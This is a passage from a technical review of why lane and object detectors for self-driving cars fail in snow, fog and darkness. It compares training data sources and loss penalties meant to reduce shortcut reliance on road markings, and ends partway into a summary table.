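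### Snow, night, and both at once

Night was harder than snow for almost every network that Sakaridis and colleagues tested, often by 10 points or more. DeepLabv3+ trained on clear weather scored 25.0 at night and 42.0 in snow, and HRNet trained on all four conditions scored 65.3 and 76.3. An exception was DeepLabv3+ trained only on night pictures, which scored 59.2 at night and 49.6 in snow. Some of the information missing from the night pictures couldn't be recovered. Crediting DeepLabv3+ for flagging exactly the areas that annotators couldn't read raised its score by 7.9 points at night, compared with 1.5 in snow.

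The road is harder to identify in snow than at night, although the overall mIoU score is lower at night. That score averages 19 classes, and some of those that suffer most at night have little to do with lanes. Trucks, for example, scored 8.3 at night and 61.7 in snow. The road scored 94.7 at night and 91.9 in snow, and the pavement scored 75.9 and 70.9. Both scores are probably lower in snow because it makes the road and pavement look alike. A developer who judged by the overall score would therefore focus on night driving, even if the car's main problem was staying on a snowy road.

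Lane detection is different because a camera needs light to pick out the lines. In the tests by Ortegon-Sarmiento and colleagues, six networks trained on clear American roads averaged 89 per cent accuracy on a normal day, 65 per cent in light snow, 63 per cent in moderate snow and 49 per cent on an ordinary night. Part of each drop may come from the change of camera mentioned earlier. Here too, the best network in clear weather was not the safest choice, since NASNet ranked first by day, with 92 per cent, but last at night, with 40 per cent. AlexNet, the oldest design, ranked last by day but lost the least accuracy in snow.

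On snowy nights the average was 14 per cent. It would have been about 22 per cent if the losses from moderate snow and from darkness had added up, though the amount of snow may have differed between day and night.

ACDC's makers deliberately recorded only one condition at a time. A network trained on all of ACDC has trained on 400 pictures of snow and 400 of night, but none of a snowy road at night, and the dataset can't be used to test that combination either. The ACG benchmark, which *BTSeg* used for testing, includes mixtures such as rain at night among its 922 pictures from older datasets.

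## Training on more varied weather

A network that finds the lane only by its paint makes no mistakes in training as long as every image shows the paint. If snow hides the paint in some images but the label still gives the lane's position, the network gets those images wrong, and training can lower the loss by making it rely more on the kerb or a snowbank. Stylized-ImageNet similarly reduced networks' reliance on texture by replacing the textures in images while keeping the labels.

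The two-weight model described earlier illustrates how strong this correction is. After training on clear roads, its weights are 1.18 for the marking cue and 0.29 for the edge cue. Suppose the next image shows a snowy road, where stray patterns give the marking input a value of 1 in the wrong direction. The margin is then about −0.9 and the learning signal about 0.7, compared with 0.007 for a clear image. This image therefore raises the edge weight about 100 times as much as a clear image would and lowers the marking weight.

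A snowy image can teach a network to find lanes without paint if it hides the paint, shows some other sign of the lane, and has a label based on extra information, such as a clear picture of the same place. If the paint still shows through the snow, the network can keep relying on it. If annotators mark only the lanes they can see, the network learns to report no lane when snow covers the lines. If the lane is always in the same part of the picture, the network can learn its position instead.

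### Recorded and labelled bad weather

The most direct way to add variety is to drive in bad weather and label the recordings. The ACDC dataset was built this way, and training on its images recovered most of the performance HRNet had lost in snow.

Even a few hundred real pictures can make a large difference. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, trained on 270,000 clear daytime pictures from Waymo Open. It scored only 6.5 out of 100 in mean average precision on 1,140 real foggy pictures from the Seeing Through Fog collection. The same kind of detector scored 25.5 after training on only about 800 of those foggy pictures and being tested on others from the same set. Some of that gain must come from the training and test pictures sharing a camera and location, as in ACDC.

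### Fog computed from depth

Researchers can also add fog to clear pictures that already have labels. Sakaridis and colleagues did this with Cityscapes, whose pictures come in stereo pairs. The shift between the left and right pictures gives rough distances, with many errors and gaps. To fix these, they divided each picture into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to the distances in each reliable patch. They then used those surfaces to fill in nearby unreliable patches of similar colour. Once every pixel has a distance, the fog equation can be used to compute the foggy picture. The original labels still apply because adding fog doesn't move anything in the picture.

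A segmentation network first trained on 2,975 clear pictures, then on 498 with computer-generated fog. The extra training raised its mIoU on 101 real foggy pictures from 34.9 to 37.8. In a separate test on computer-generated fog, the gain was larger for parts of the scene more than 50 metres away, where fog has the most effect. In a matching experiment, an object detector's score for cars rose from 30.5 to 34.6, but its score for people stayed about the same.

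Networks trained on simulated fog of one density did well in lighter fog, but their scores dropped in denser fog. Training on fog with a visibility of 150 metres gave a score of 36.1 on the real pictures, compared with 37.8 for fog with a visibility of 300 metres, probably because most of the real fog was light or medium.

Sakaridis and colleagues also tested a seemingly simpler approach, removing the fog from the picture before the network processes it. All three methods they tried lowered the original network's score, from 34.9 to between 29.3 and 34.7.

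Adding simulated fog to training images is of limited use in reducing a network's reliance on road markings. Painted lines stay visible longer than kerbs as fog thickens, so the network can lower its training loss by learning to detect fainter paint. That would help in real fog, but not on a road where snow has covered the lines.

### Traces of the simulation

Simulated weather can also create a new shortcut. Where the distance map is wrong, the fog may change abruptly along the outline of a car. A network could learn to find cars by that abrupt change, which real fog doesn't have.

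*ITSA* (Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2022) found similar shortcuts in stereo networks, which estimate distance by matching a left picture to a right one. Networks trained on computer-generated scenes relied on colours matching closely between the two pictures. They also relied too much on local colour, lighting and texture in one of them. Both shortcuts worked in the artificial scenes but failed in real ones.

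Sakaridis and colleagues found that the quality of the distance map affects the result. When they filled holes in the map by copying the nearest known distance, the network scored 36.2 on real fog instead of 37.8. With a less suitable training schedule, every version of the computed fog made the network worse.

The 2026 study of synthetic fog is more discouraging. Its detector scored 26.4 on synthetic fog after training on clear pictures, and 31.9 after training on the same pictures with synthetic fog added. On real fog, the detector trained on clear pictures scored 6.5, the one trained on synthetic fog scored 6.3, and a third, trained on a mixture of fog densities, scored 5.9. Training on synthetic fog therefore did not improve detection in real fog. Artefacts of the simulation are one possible reason. Another is that all three detectors did so badly on the new camera and roads that better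 handling of fog would barely have affected their scores.

The researchers then trained the detectors that had learned from simulated fog further on the real foggy pictures. At the usual learning rate, the detectors scored 24.5 and 24.9, slightly worse than the 25.5 from real pictures alone. At ten times that rate, the scores rose to 25.7 and 26.1, perhaps because larger steps overwrote more of what the detectors had learned from the simulation. The best result, 26.7, came from an older fog simulation, although 22 volunteers had judged the new fog more realistic in 93 per cent of comparisons. How realistic the pictures look to people is therefore a poor predictor of how useful they will be for training.

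A gain of about one point on a test set of roughly 170 pictures is weak evidence of any benefit. The gain in the earlier study was larger, possibly because its network already coped fairly well with the test roads. For now, computed fog looks like a modest supplement to real fog. A network's score on computed fog is of little use for predicting how it will do in real fog.

### Labels from another network

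Unlabelled recordings of bad weather are much cheaper than labelled ones. In self-training, a network called the teacher, trained on clear-weather pictures, labels the bad-weather recordings. A second network, the student, then trains on those labels, often only the ones the teacher assigned with more confidence. The two networks may have the same design, and the process can run for several rounds.

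This method's weakness is that the teacher's shortcuts affect its labels. In snow, noise in the marking input often makes the two-weight model answer wrongly. If the model trains on its own labels for snowy images, its existing weights already reproduce every label exactly, including the wrong ones. The paint rule then makes no training errors, so training doesn't move the model towards the edge cue. This may partly explain why six of the eight adaptation methods tested on ACDC lowered the network's score.

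The labels have to come from conditions where the shortcut still works or from a teacher that doesn't rely on it. Sakaridis and colleagues used the first approach. They trained a network on clear pictures, used it to label 20,000 other clear pictures, and then added simulated fog to those 20,000. The student network was trained to produce the same labels from the foggy versions. RefineNet, a newer segmentation network, scored 44.3 on real fog before any fog training and 46.3 after training on the 498 foggy pictures with human labels. Adding the 20,000 pictures with transferred labels raised the score to 49.7.

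That experiment still used computed fog. To do the same with real snow, a developer would need a second drive along the same route in clear weather, as in ACDC. Labels for the road and kerb could carry over fairly well between the two drives, but the cars and pedestrians would have moved, so they would need new labels.

*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* takes the second approach. Large pretrained models label real recordings of bad weather, and YOLOv8, a small and fast object detector, trains on those labels. The paper reports a substantial improvement in tests covering 25 combinations of route, weather and lighting. The detector's design is unchanged, so it runs as fast as before. The large models probably make different mistakes from the detector, so their labels can correct some of its errors. However, if the large models also relied on road markings, the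 detector would learn to do the same.

### Generated weather video

World models are networks trained on large amounts of video to generate realistic scenes that change over time. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted NVIDIA's world model to driving, using about 20,000 hours of recordings. To make a training clip, software uses the labels of a real drive to draw the lane lines, road edges, traffic signs and surrounding vehicles as a simple video from the car's viewpoint. A language model rewrites the description of the scene, for example from a clear evening to a snowy one, and the world model generates a realistic video that follows both the simple video and the new description. Another model checks the clips for visible faults and discards about 3 per cent. The labels of the original drive also apply to the new video.

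The researchers tested the generated clips by training a lane detector, LATR, on 2,000 real clips, with and without 2,000 generated ones. They also tried Albumentations, an ordinary image-editing library that adds simple rain, fog and darkness to existing pictures. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on real test clips.

| Test clips | Real clips only | With simple image edits | With generated video |
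|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.2 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Rain | 45.8 | 48.3 | 50.6 |
| Fog | 52.4 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Night | 54.7 | 55.8 | 58.1 |

Generated video helped in every condition, but in rain and fog the simple edits achieved about half the same gain. The benefit also shrank as real data increased. In fog, it fell from 9.4 per cent with 2,000 real clips to 2.4 per cent with 20,000. In a related test of 3D object detection, generated clips raised the score in fog from 26.5 to 30.8, while ten times as many real clips raised it to 41.8. The world model also generated snow, but the lane results have no separate score for it.

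In *HG-Lane*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used pretrained image generators to turn clear pictures from the CULane dataset into snowy, rainy, foggy, dusk and night scenes, then trained a lane detector called CLRNet on the mixture. It scored 84.9 on generated snow, compared with 51.8 for the same detector trained on an equal number of clear pictures, so the improvement came from the variety of the data rather than the amount. The gain was smaller on 200 real snowy pictures, where the score rose from 35.4 to 55.7. In real fog, it rose from 50.0 to 65.6.

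These are the largest gains on real pictures from any artificial weather described here, but they may have little to do with reliance on paint. To keep the labels valid, Zhao and colleagues give the generator an outline of the original scene with the lane lines drawn in. The generated snow probably leaves most lines visible as a result, so the detector can improve by learning to recognise paint in unfamiliar surroundings. A generator could produce more useful snow if its outline left out the painted lines but kept the kerbs, posts and buildings. The label would stay the same, and the detector would have to find the lane from the rest of the scene.

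Cosmos-Drive-Dreams may have the same limitation, since its world model also receives the lane lines as input.

In *AutoAWG*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) convert real video to other weather, taking special care to preserve vehicles, pedestrians and signs. Adding their generated frames to nuScenes raised a camera-based object detector's score from 35.5 to 37.5. They added only sunny, rainy and night scenes, to match the test data, so the result doesn't cover snow or fog.

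Their measure of quality also has a drawback. They ran an existing detector on the converted frames and counted the small drop in its score, from 35.5 on the original frames to 33.8, as a success because it meant the objects were still recognisable. But weather that barely lowers an existing detector's score also gives a new detector little to learn. A better test would be whether people can still label objects that the existing detector misses.

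A generator also needs examples of the weather it should produce. Hu and colleagues had no suitable snowy or foggy video, so they made short clips from ACDC's still pictures by zooming gradually towards the point where the road meets the horizon. The snow their generator produces is therefore based largely on ACDC's 1,000 snowy pictures from Switzerland.

### Floods, dust and snow at night

Training on snow does not prepare a network for every condition that hides road markings. Standing water can cover both the paint and the kerb, and it adds reflections of the sky and buildings. Snowy pictures contain few such reflections, so training on them would do little to stop a network from mistaking a reflection's edge for a lane line. Some of the training should still carry over, since a network that has learned to use roadside posts in snow could also use them beside a flooded road.

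Dust is closer to fog because it also covers the scene in haze, but the haze is often brown. The 2026 fog simulation makes its fog a neutral grey to match real fog, so it gives a network no examples of coloured haze to train on. Varying the colour would be an easy improvement, even if some of the results looked less like fog.

Combinations of conditions are harder to cover than single conditions. Six kinds of weather, four kinds of light, five road surfaces and five types of road make 600 combinations. Covering them all at ACDC's rate of 400 training pictures per condition and 3.3 hours of labelling per picture would take 240,000 pictures and almost 800,000 hours. One more factor with three values would triple both numbers.

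A network may not need examples of every combination of conditions if it can combine what it has learned about each one. The evidence for this is mixed. Training on one ACDC condition helped considerably with the others. But the lane detectors tested in Quebec, which had not trained on snow or darkness, did worse on snowy nights than the separate effects of the two would suggest.

Generated video makes unusual combinations of weather and place much easier to produce. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the language model turned a night drive past palm trees into a snowy night drive past palm trees. Such a clip is unlikely to match many real roads, but it shows snow outside the places where it usually falls, so a network cannot use one to predict the other. Developers would still need real recordings of snow at night to test whether the training had worked.

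### What large-scale pretraining adds

Developers can now start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of images, which may ease the problem of coverage. Those images probably include some of floods, dust storms and snow at night, even if no driving dataset does. The model may therefore already have features that work in those conditions, in which case a developer would need far fewer labelled examples to use those features.

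Several results support this. The OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models described earlier relied more on shape than on texture, which should help when snow changes how surfaces look. Zhao and colleagues' image generators could draw snow on Beijing streets without further training. The most direct evidence is the work with YOLOv8, in which labels from large pretrained models improved a smaller detector in real bad weather. However, that work tested object detection, which is a different task from finding a lane whose lines are buried in snow.

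Pretraining also doesn't determine which features the finished network uses. A developer normally adds an output layer and trains it on driving pictures. If the paint is clear in all of those pictures, the output layer can still rely mostly on paint. The Waterbirds network similarly relied too much on the background, despite its earlier training on ImageNet. Pretraining probably reduces the number of snowy pictures a developer needs, perhaps by a lot, but is unlikely to reduce it to zero.

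### What each source costs and can repair

The sources differ in cost and in which of the three causes of failure they can address: unused evidence, look-alikes and missing evidence.

| Source | Main cost | Failures it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled recordings | Waiting for the weather, then hours of labelling per picture | Unused evidence and look-alikes |
| Fog computed from depth | A good distance map for every picture | Unused evidence, mainly faint cues |
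| Self-training | Unlabelled recordings, plus a clear-weather drive or a better teacher | Unused evidence and look-alikes, if the labels are right |
| Generated video | Computing power, and real pictures for training the generator and testing the results | Faint or unfamiliar paint; buried paint only if the generator hides the lines |

The computing power needed for generated weather varies widely. Zhao and colleagues ran ready-made generators on a single consumer graphics card, while Hu and colleagues trained their own on eight data-centre processors. Real recordings are better than generated weather for covering things that look like road markings, because they show ruts, ploughed ridges and dried brine where these occur on the road. A company with a winter test programme can collect many such recordings, but it still has to label them.

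Training data cannot supply information that is missing from an image, and the wrong kind can make the network less reliable. If slush covers the lens and the label still gives the lane's position, the network can lower its loss only by learning where lanes usually are. It may then predict a lane with some confidence from an image that shows nothing. Such images are better used to train the network to mark unreadable areas, and ACDC's "invalid" masks could serve as labels.

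## Penalising reliance on a cue

The average loss L(w) doesn't depend on which cue a network uses, but developers can add a term that does:

total loss = L(w) + λR(w).

Here R(w) measures the network's reliance on a cue, and λ sets how heavily that reliance is penalised. At λ = 0, training is unchanged. If λ is very large, the network avoids the cue even where this leads to wrong answers.

In principle, a penalty needs no new pictures of snow, but the designer usually has to know something about the shortcut. Some methods need a mask over the cue in each picture, others need a label for each picture's group, such as its weather, and a few need neither. Several of the methods below aren't strictly penalties, because they change which errors count or what the network receives, but they are also meant to reduce reliance on the cue.

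### Marking the cue

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised a network's sensitivity to pixels that a person had marked as irrelevant. They set A_nd to 1 if pixel d of image n should not matter and to 0 otherwise, then added this term to the loss:

λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²,

where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k for image n. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities would change if the pixel changed slightly.

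One test of this penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent in the test. A network penalised for relying on the squares scored about 96 per cent in the test, matching the same design on digits without squares.

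People don't have to mark every training picture. In a smaller experiment with two possible rules, marking about 5 per cent of the pictures made the network switch from one rule to the other. Fifty marked pictures, or 0.2 per cent, were enough when every training batch included some of them.

Setting λ is harder, because a network that uses the shortcut also scores well on held-out pictures that contain it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss. If λ is much too large, the network does no better than guessing.

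Another version of the method does not need a person to mark the irrelevant pixels. It trains one network, finds the pixels to which that network is most sensitive, and trains a second network with a penalty for relying on them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network reached normal accuracy. But networks trained in later rounds partly relied on the squares again, so a person still has to judge which network to trust.

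Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, mark the relevant parts of an image rather than the cues to ignore. They used the loss L_act + λL_AFP to fine-tune large pretrained models that control robot arms. L_act measures errors in the robot's actions, and L_AFP is the squared difference between the model's attention over the image and a mask that covers the robot and the objects it needs. When the gradients of the two terms conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the attention term's gradient.

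The researchers then scattered three to five unrelated objects on the table. One model, π0.5, completed a simulated coffee-making task in 58 per cent of attempts after ordinary fine-tuning and in 85 per cent with the attention term. On the familiar table, its success rate rose only from 90 to 92 per cent.

A lane dataset already records where the lines are, so making a mask over the paint would take almost no extra work, but it is less clear how to use the mask. Marking the paint as relevant would not reduce the network's reliance on it, and marking it as irrelevant would discourage the network from using a cue that is nearly always right.

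### The price of penalising a true cue

The earlier two-weight model can put numbers on this cost. In training, its marking cue has a strength of 4, its edge cue has a strength of 1, and both are always right. The derivative of the model's output with respect to the marking input is simply w₁, so a penalty on the squared gradient becomes (λ/2)w₁². Each training step is then

w₁ ← w₁ + η(4s − λw₁) and w₂ ← w₂ + ηs.

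With λ = 0.1, the marking weight grows quickly at first, then shrinks once the penalty outweighs the fading learning signal s. The edge weight has no penalty and keeps growing. At a margin of 5, the marking weight is about 0.28 and the edge weight about 3.9. Reaching that margin takes roughly 30 times as many steps.

Suppose that in use, though not in training, the edge reading carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1, because kerbs are worn or in shadow. In snow the marking input also carries only noise of that size. The last row of the table is for a model without a penalty, trained with the marking input set to zero in half of the images until its margin on those images reached 5. (This is a constructed illustration, and all its numbers are invented or follow from invented ones.)

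| Training | Marking weight | Edge weight | Right on clear roads | Right in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.18 | 0.29 | nearly 100% | 60% |
| Penalty on the marking weight | 0.28 | 3.9 | 90% | 84% |
| Marking hidden in half of the images | 1.1 | 5.0 | 97% | 84% |

The penalty raises accuracy by 24 points in snow and lowers it by 10 on clear roads. Over a year, the penalised model would make fewer mistakes than the ordinary one only if more than about 29 per cent of the driving were on snow-covered roads.

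A milder penalty would give a better trade-off. Weights of 0.83 and 1.67 also give a margin of 5, and that model would be right 99.9 per cent of the time on clear roads and 81 per cent in snow. But a penalty that is too mild has almost no effect. With λ = 0.01, the weights at the same margin would be about 1.17 and 0.31, almost the same as in ordinary training. All of these models classify every training image correctly, so a developer who has only clear images can't tell which λ is best.

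The result also depends on the edge cue being less noisy in training than in use. If the training images had contained the same noise, a model that relied mainly on the edge would have made mistakes on them, and training would have kept more weight on the paint.

### Hiding the cue at random

In the example, hiding the marking in half of the images gives the same accuracy in snow as the penalty and loses only 3 points on clear roads. The penalty increases the loss whenever the model uses the marking, whereas hiding the marking increases it only when the model fails without it. The model can still use both cues when the marking is visible.

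As in the reliance tests proposed earlier, simulated images are safer than edited photos, because erasing lines from a real photo could leave traces that the network learns to use.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) tested random hiding in a comparison of driving networks in the CARLA simulator. The cue was the car's recent past, which allows a network to copy the last action instead of reacting to the road. The networks received seven video frames and drove 100 routes in dense traffic. An ordinary network completed 34.1 routes on average and ran out of time on 36.1, often because it stopped and never restarted. Randomly erasing the older frames during training cut the timeouts to 20.3 but raised the number of completed routes only to 35.6. That gain is well within the variation between training runs, so random hiding weakened the shortcut but did not clearly improve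 the driving.

### Training for the worst group

If every training picture has a group label, developers can minimise the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over w: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum covers the n_g pictures in group g. In the earlier example with snow in 0.5 per cent of the pictures, a 50-point improvement in snow barely changed the average error. Here all of it would count, because snow is the worst group.

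*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on Waterbirds, where the smallest group has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. With the usual settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1 per cent on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that the network had to sort by hair colour. Large networks can memorise every training picture, including the rare ones. This brings the training error close to zero in all groups and leaves the worst-group formula with almost no error to reduce.

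The researchers therefore made memorising harder by raising the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 and 86.7 per cent, while average accuracy fell by about a point. The same penalty made ordinary training worse, cutting worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 21.3 per cent, because a network that can't fit every example fails on the rare group first. Stopping training early had similar effects.

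For driving, the groups could be defined by the weather tags that many datasets already have, although some of those tags are wrong. A more serious problem is that the group with the highest error may be the one whose images contain the least evidence. If thick fog hides the road completely, no network can reduce the error on those images, yet that group will dominate training. One remedy is to subtract from each group's error a baseline for how hard the group is, but this requires estimating the baseline.

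Like ordinary training, worst-group training does nothing for a condition that is absent from the data.

### One rule for every environment

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a method based on how cues behave across groups of data, which they call environments. They argue that minimising the worst environment's error amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors. If a misleading cue helps in all the training environments, no choice of weights in that average will stop the model from relying on it.

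Their method, usually shortened to IRM, looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every environment. The practical version minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ(∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)²],

where Φ is the network's output and Rₑ its average loss in environment e. The number w only serves as a test. If scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative there isn't zero and the penalty applies.

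*Fishr* (2021) describes the standard test, Colored MNIST, in which a network classifies handwritten digits, each coloured red or green, as below 5 or not. Colour agrees with the label in 90 per cent of the pictures in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75 per cent accuracy.

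For a cue that is right with probability p, the output with the lowest loss is ln(p/(1 − p)). A network that uses colour should therefore output 2.2 in one environment and 1.4 in the other, so no single scaling of its output minimises the loss in both. Shape is right 75 per cent of the time in both environments, so a network that uses shape should output 1.1 in each, and its penalty is zero. In the experiments reported in *Gradient Starvation*, a network with ordinary training scored 23.7 per cent in the test and one trained with IRM scored 67.1 per cent. A network that saw only grey digits scored 73.0 per cent.

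Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) may not reduce reliance on road markings, because a visible painted line shows the lane in snow just as it does in sunshine. It is more likely to discourage a general detector of long bright lines, because in snow some of those lines are ruts and ridges. IRM could therefore help a network avoid mistaking ruts and ridges for markings, but it still needs snowy images in training.

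### Penalising large outputs

Spectral decoupling, the remedy proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, needs neither masks nor groups. It adds a penalty on the network's outputs before they become probabilities:

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ ŷᵢ².

In ordinary training, the network's output for an easy example keeps growing, while its output for an exception to the shortcut may end up barely on the correct side of the decision boundary. The penalty gives every example the same moderate target. The network needs another cue to reach that target on the exceptions, and becoming more confident on the easy examples no longer lowers the loss.

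On Colored MNIST, a network trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4 per cent, slightly better than IRM, without using labels for which environment each picture came from. The network had still learned to use colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, it was right 9.4 per cent of the time, the same as the ordinary network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh colour. That would suit driving, where a network should keep using road markings and also learn other cues.

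On CelebA, a modified version of the method with four settings to tune raised accuracy for blond men, the rarest group, from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent, while average accuracy fell by 3 points. On Colored MNIST, the settings for all the compared methods were chosen using the test environment, which the paper acknowledges isn't possible in general.

Spectral decoupling would not change the balance of weights in the two-weight model. The penalty depends only on the output, and both cues always appear together in that model's training images, so each step would still change the marking weight four times as much as the edge weight. The method needs some training images in which the cues disagree or one is missing.

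### Stereo networks in rain and at night

The method that Chuah and colleagues developed for stereo networks, ITSA, assumes that shortcuts are sensitive to small changes in the picture. It changes each picture x slightly, in the direction that affects the network's features z most, and penalises the difference:

x* = x + ε∇ₓz/‖∇ₓz‖, with the penalty (λ/2)(‖z_left − z*_left‖ + ‖z_right − z*_right‖).

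They trained three networks on computer-generated scenes with this penalty, called ITSA. For comparison, they trained the same designs on the same scenes without it, then fine-tuned them on real pictures from KITTI, which has only clear weather. The table gives the percentage of pixels with a large error, so lower is better. Each pair lists the fine-tuned network first and the ITSA network second.

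| Network | Sun | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 3.9 / 4.8 | 11.5 / 9.4 | 6.5 / 6.3 | 16.7 / 8.6 |
| GwcNet | 3.1 / 4.4 | 12.3 / 9.8 | 6.0 / 5.9 | 25.3 / 9.4 |
| CFNet | 1.8 / 3.4 | 5.2 / 5.3 | 1.6 / 4.3 | 11.6 / 9.0 |

ITSA was better than fine-tuning for all three networks at night and worse for all three in sunshine. In fog, the two methods performed almost equally for two networks, but fine-tuning was much better for CFNet. Fine-tuning and ITSA use different data, so the table doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The researchers also tested CFNet with neither method, which gives a fairer comparison. Its error was 16.2 per cent at night and 10.7 per cent in rain, and ITSA roughly halved both.

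Most of ITSA's benefit may come from the altered pictures rather than the penalty. On KITTI, PSMNet's error was 29.3 per cent after ordinary training on generated scenes. Adding the altered pictures to the training data lowered it to 8.6 per cent, and adding the penalty as well lowered it to 5.8 per cent.

Large errors remained in heavy rain and very low light, and Chuah and colleagues attribute them mainly to too little light, lens glare and reflections from wet ground. In some of these cases the image lacks the evidence the network needs, and no penalty can restore it. ITSA might also fail to reduce reliance on painted markings, because small changes to the pixels disrupt a bold white line less than they do a faint kerb.

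### Priming a driving network

Wen and colleagues' own method, priming, gives the network a better shortcut to use in place of the bad one. The designer chooses a trustworthy part of the input, k(x). A small module g makes a rough estimate from that part alone, and the main network f receives the estimate together with the full input:

ζ = g(k(x)) and ŷ = f(x, ζ).

Both parts train with the ordinary loss, without a penalty term. Training tends to find simple rules first, and "start from the rough estimate" is a very simple one. The designer doesn't have to identify the shortcut, but does have to know where the reliable information is.

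For driving, the researchers chose the most recent video frame as k(x). A network that received only this frame rarely waited too long, but it couldn't judge its own speed and completed 13.1 of the 100 routes. With priming, the network completed 49.3 routes, compared with 34.1 after ordinary training, and timeouts fell from 36.1 to 12.0. When the small module received all the frames instead of the latest one, the network completed 37.1 routes. The choice of k(x) therefore accounts for most of the gain, and the researchers warn that a bad choice can make the network worse.

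A lane detector could use the same design, with k(x) as a copy of the picture after software has removed the lane markings. The rough estimate would then have to come from kerbs, posts and traffic, and the main network could still use the markings to refine it. This is only a suggestion, and its success would depend on how well the software removed the markings.

### Whether penalties beat ordinary training

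Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who devised IRM, later compared methods for coping with changed conditions and found little gain over well-tuned ordinary training. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with animal photographs in varied settings, IRM scored 41.5 per cent on the shifted test and ordinary training scored 42.6. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that the original IRM code did no better than ordinary training on another set of coloured digits, although a network given grey digits solved the task.

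Even the success on Colored MNIST depends on the settings. The original settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which chose a λ of about 91,000, applied in full after 190 training steps. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) found that the original version worked only if λ jumped to its high value between roughly 200 and 300 steps. Adding batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, made it more reliable. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) found that IRM's accuracy fell as the training data moved gradually away from the original design. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also reports failures, most clearly on versions of the test in which colour was the stable cue.

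Penalties can make a large difference when there is one strong shortcut and the designer has identified it. Worst-group training produced gains of 25 points or more on Waterbirds and CelebA, and careful tuning of ordinary training is unlikely to close gaps that large. A comparison that averages over many kinds of change would include some in which no single shortcut causes the failures and where a penalty can therefore do little.

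The objection about tuning is harder to answer, because choosing λ well takes test pictures from the difficult condition, and a developer who has them could train on them instead. Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set, the repair described earlier, slightly outperformed worst-group training on Waterbirds. A penalty for relying on paint would therefore have to beat a baseline that uses the same few hundred snowy pictures as training data. The case for IRM looks weak, but the case for worst-group training is much stronger, provided that the training set includes the condition that matters.

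### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* what happens when a picture contains two shortcuts. They pasted cars onto backgrounds and added another object beside each car. The network had to tell urban cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95 per cent of the training pictures. For example, a fire hydrant usually appeared with an urban car.

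The table shows how many points of accuracy each network lost, relative to the usual mixture, when the background, the object or both did not match the car. "Worst-group" is the training method that Sagawa and colleagues tested.

| Training | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Worst-group, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
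| Worst-group, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Worst-group, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When only the background was labelled, the network relied less on the background, but its reliance on the object more than doubled. Labelling only the object had the reverse effect. Retraining the last layer with labels for one shortcut also increased reliance on the other, but by less.

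A lane detector could easily behave the same way. If training discourages the use of paint, the next easiest cue may be the border between tarmac and grass, which snow also covers, or the lane's usual position in the image. The detector would then do well on the test for reliance on paint but still fail in snow.

One approach is to label every known shortcut. This reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were mismatched from 69.2 to 16.4 points, but accuracy on the usual mixture fell from 97.6 to 91.6 per cent. Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble, which kept accuracy on the usual mixture at 96.7 per cent. It trains a separate output layer for each kind of change, such as swapped backgrounds or swapped objects. A further layer estimates which kind of change a new picture shows and weights the other layers' outputs accordingly. The designer has to know the types of shortcut, but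 nobody has to label the shortcuts in individual pictures.

Some methods in this experiment strengthened a second shortcut, but spectral decoupling reduced reliance on the object and left reliance on the background almost unchanged. When Li and colleagues tested it on ordinary ImageNet photographs for shortcuts in texture, background and watermarks, however, it slightly increased reliance on some of them. A developer who penalises reliance on road paint should therefore measure reliance on the verge, the traffic and the usual lane position before and after adding the penalty.

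### What has been tried on driving data

The pictures of urban and country cars test classification rather than driving. Of the methods discussed here, only ITSA, priming and the random erasing of past frames have results on driving tasks, and the results for the last two come from a simulator.

| Method | What the designer must supply | Where researchers tested it |
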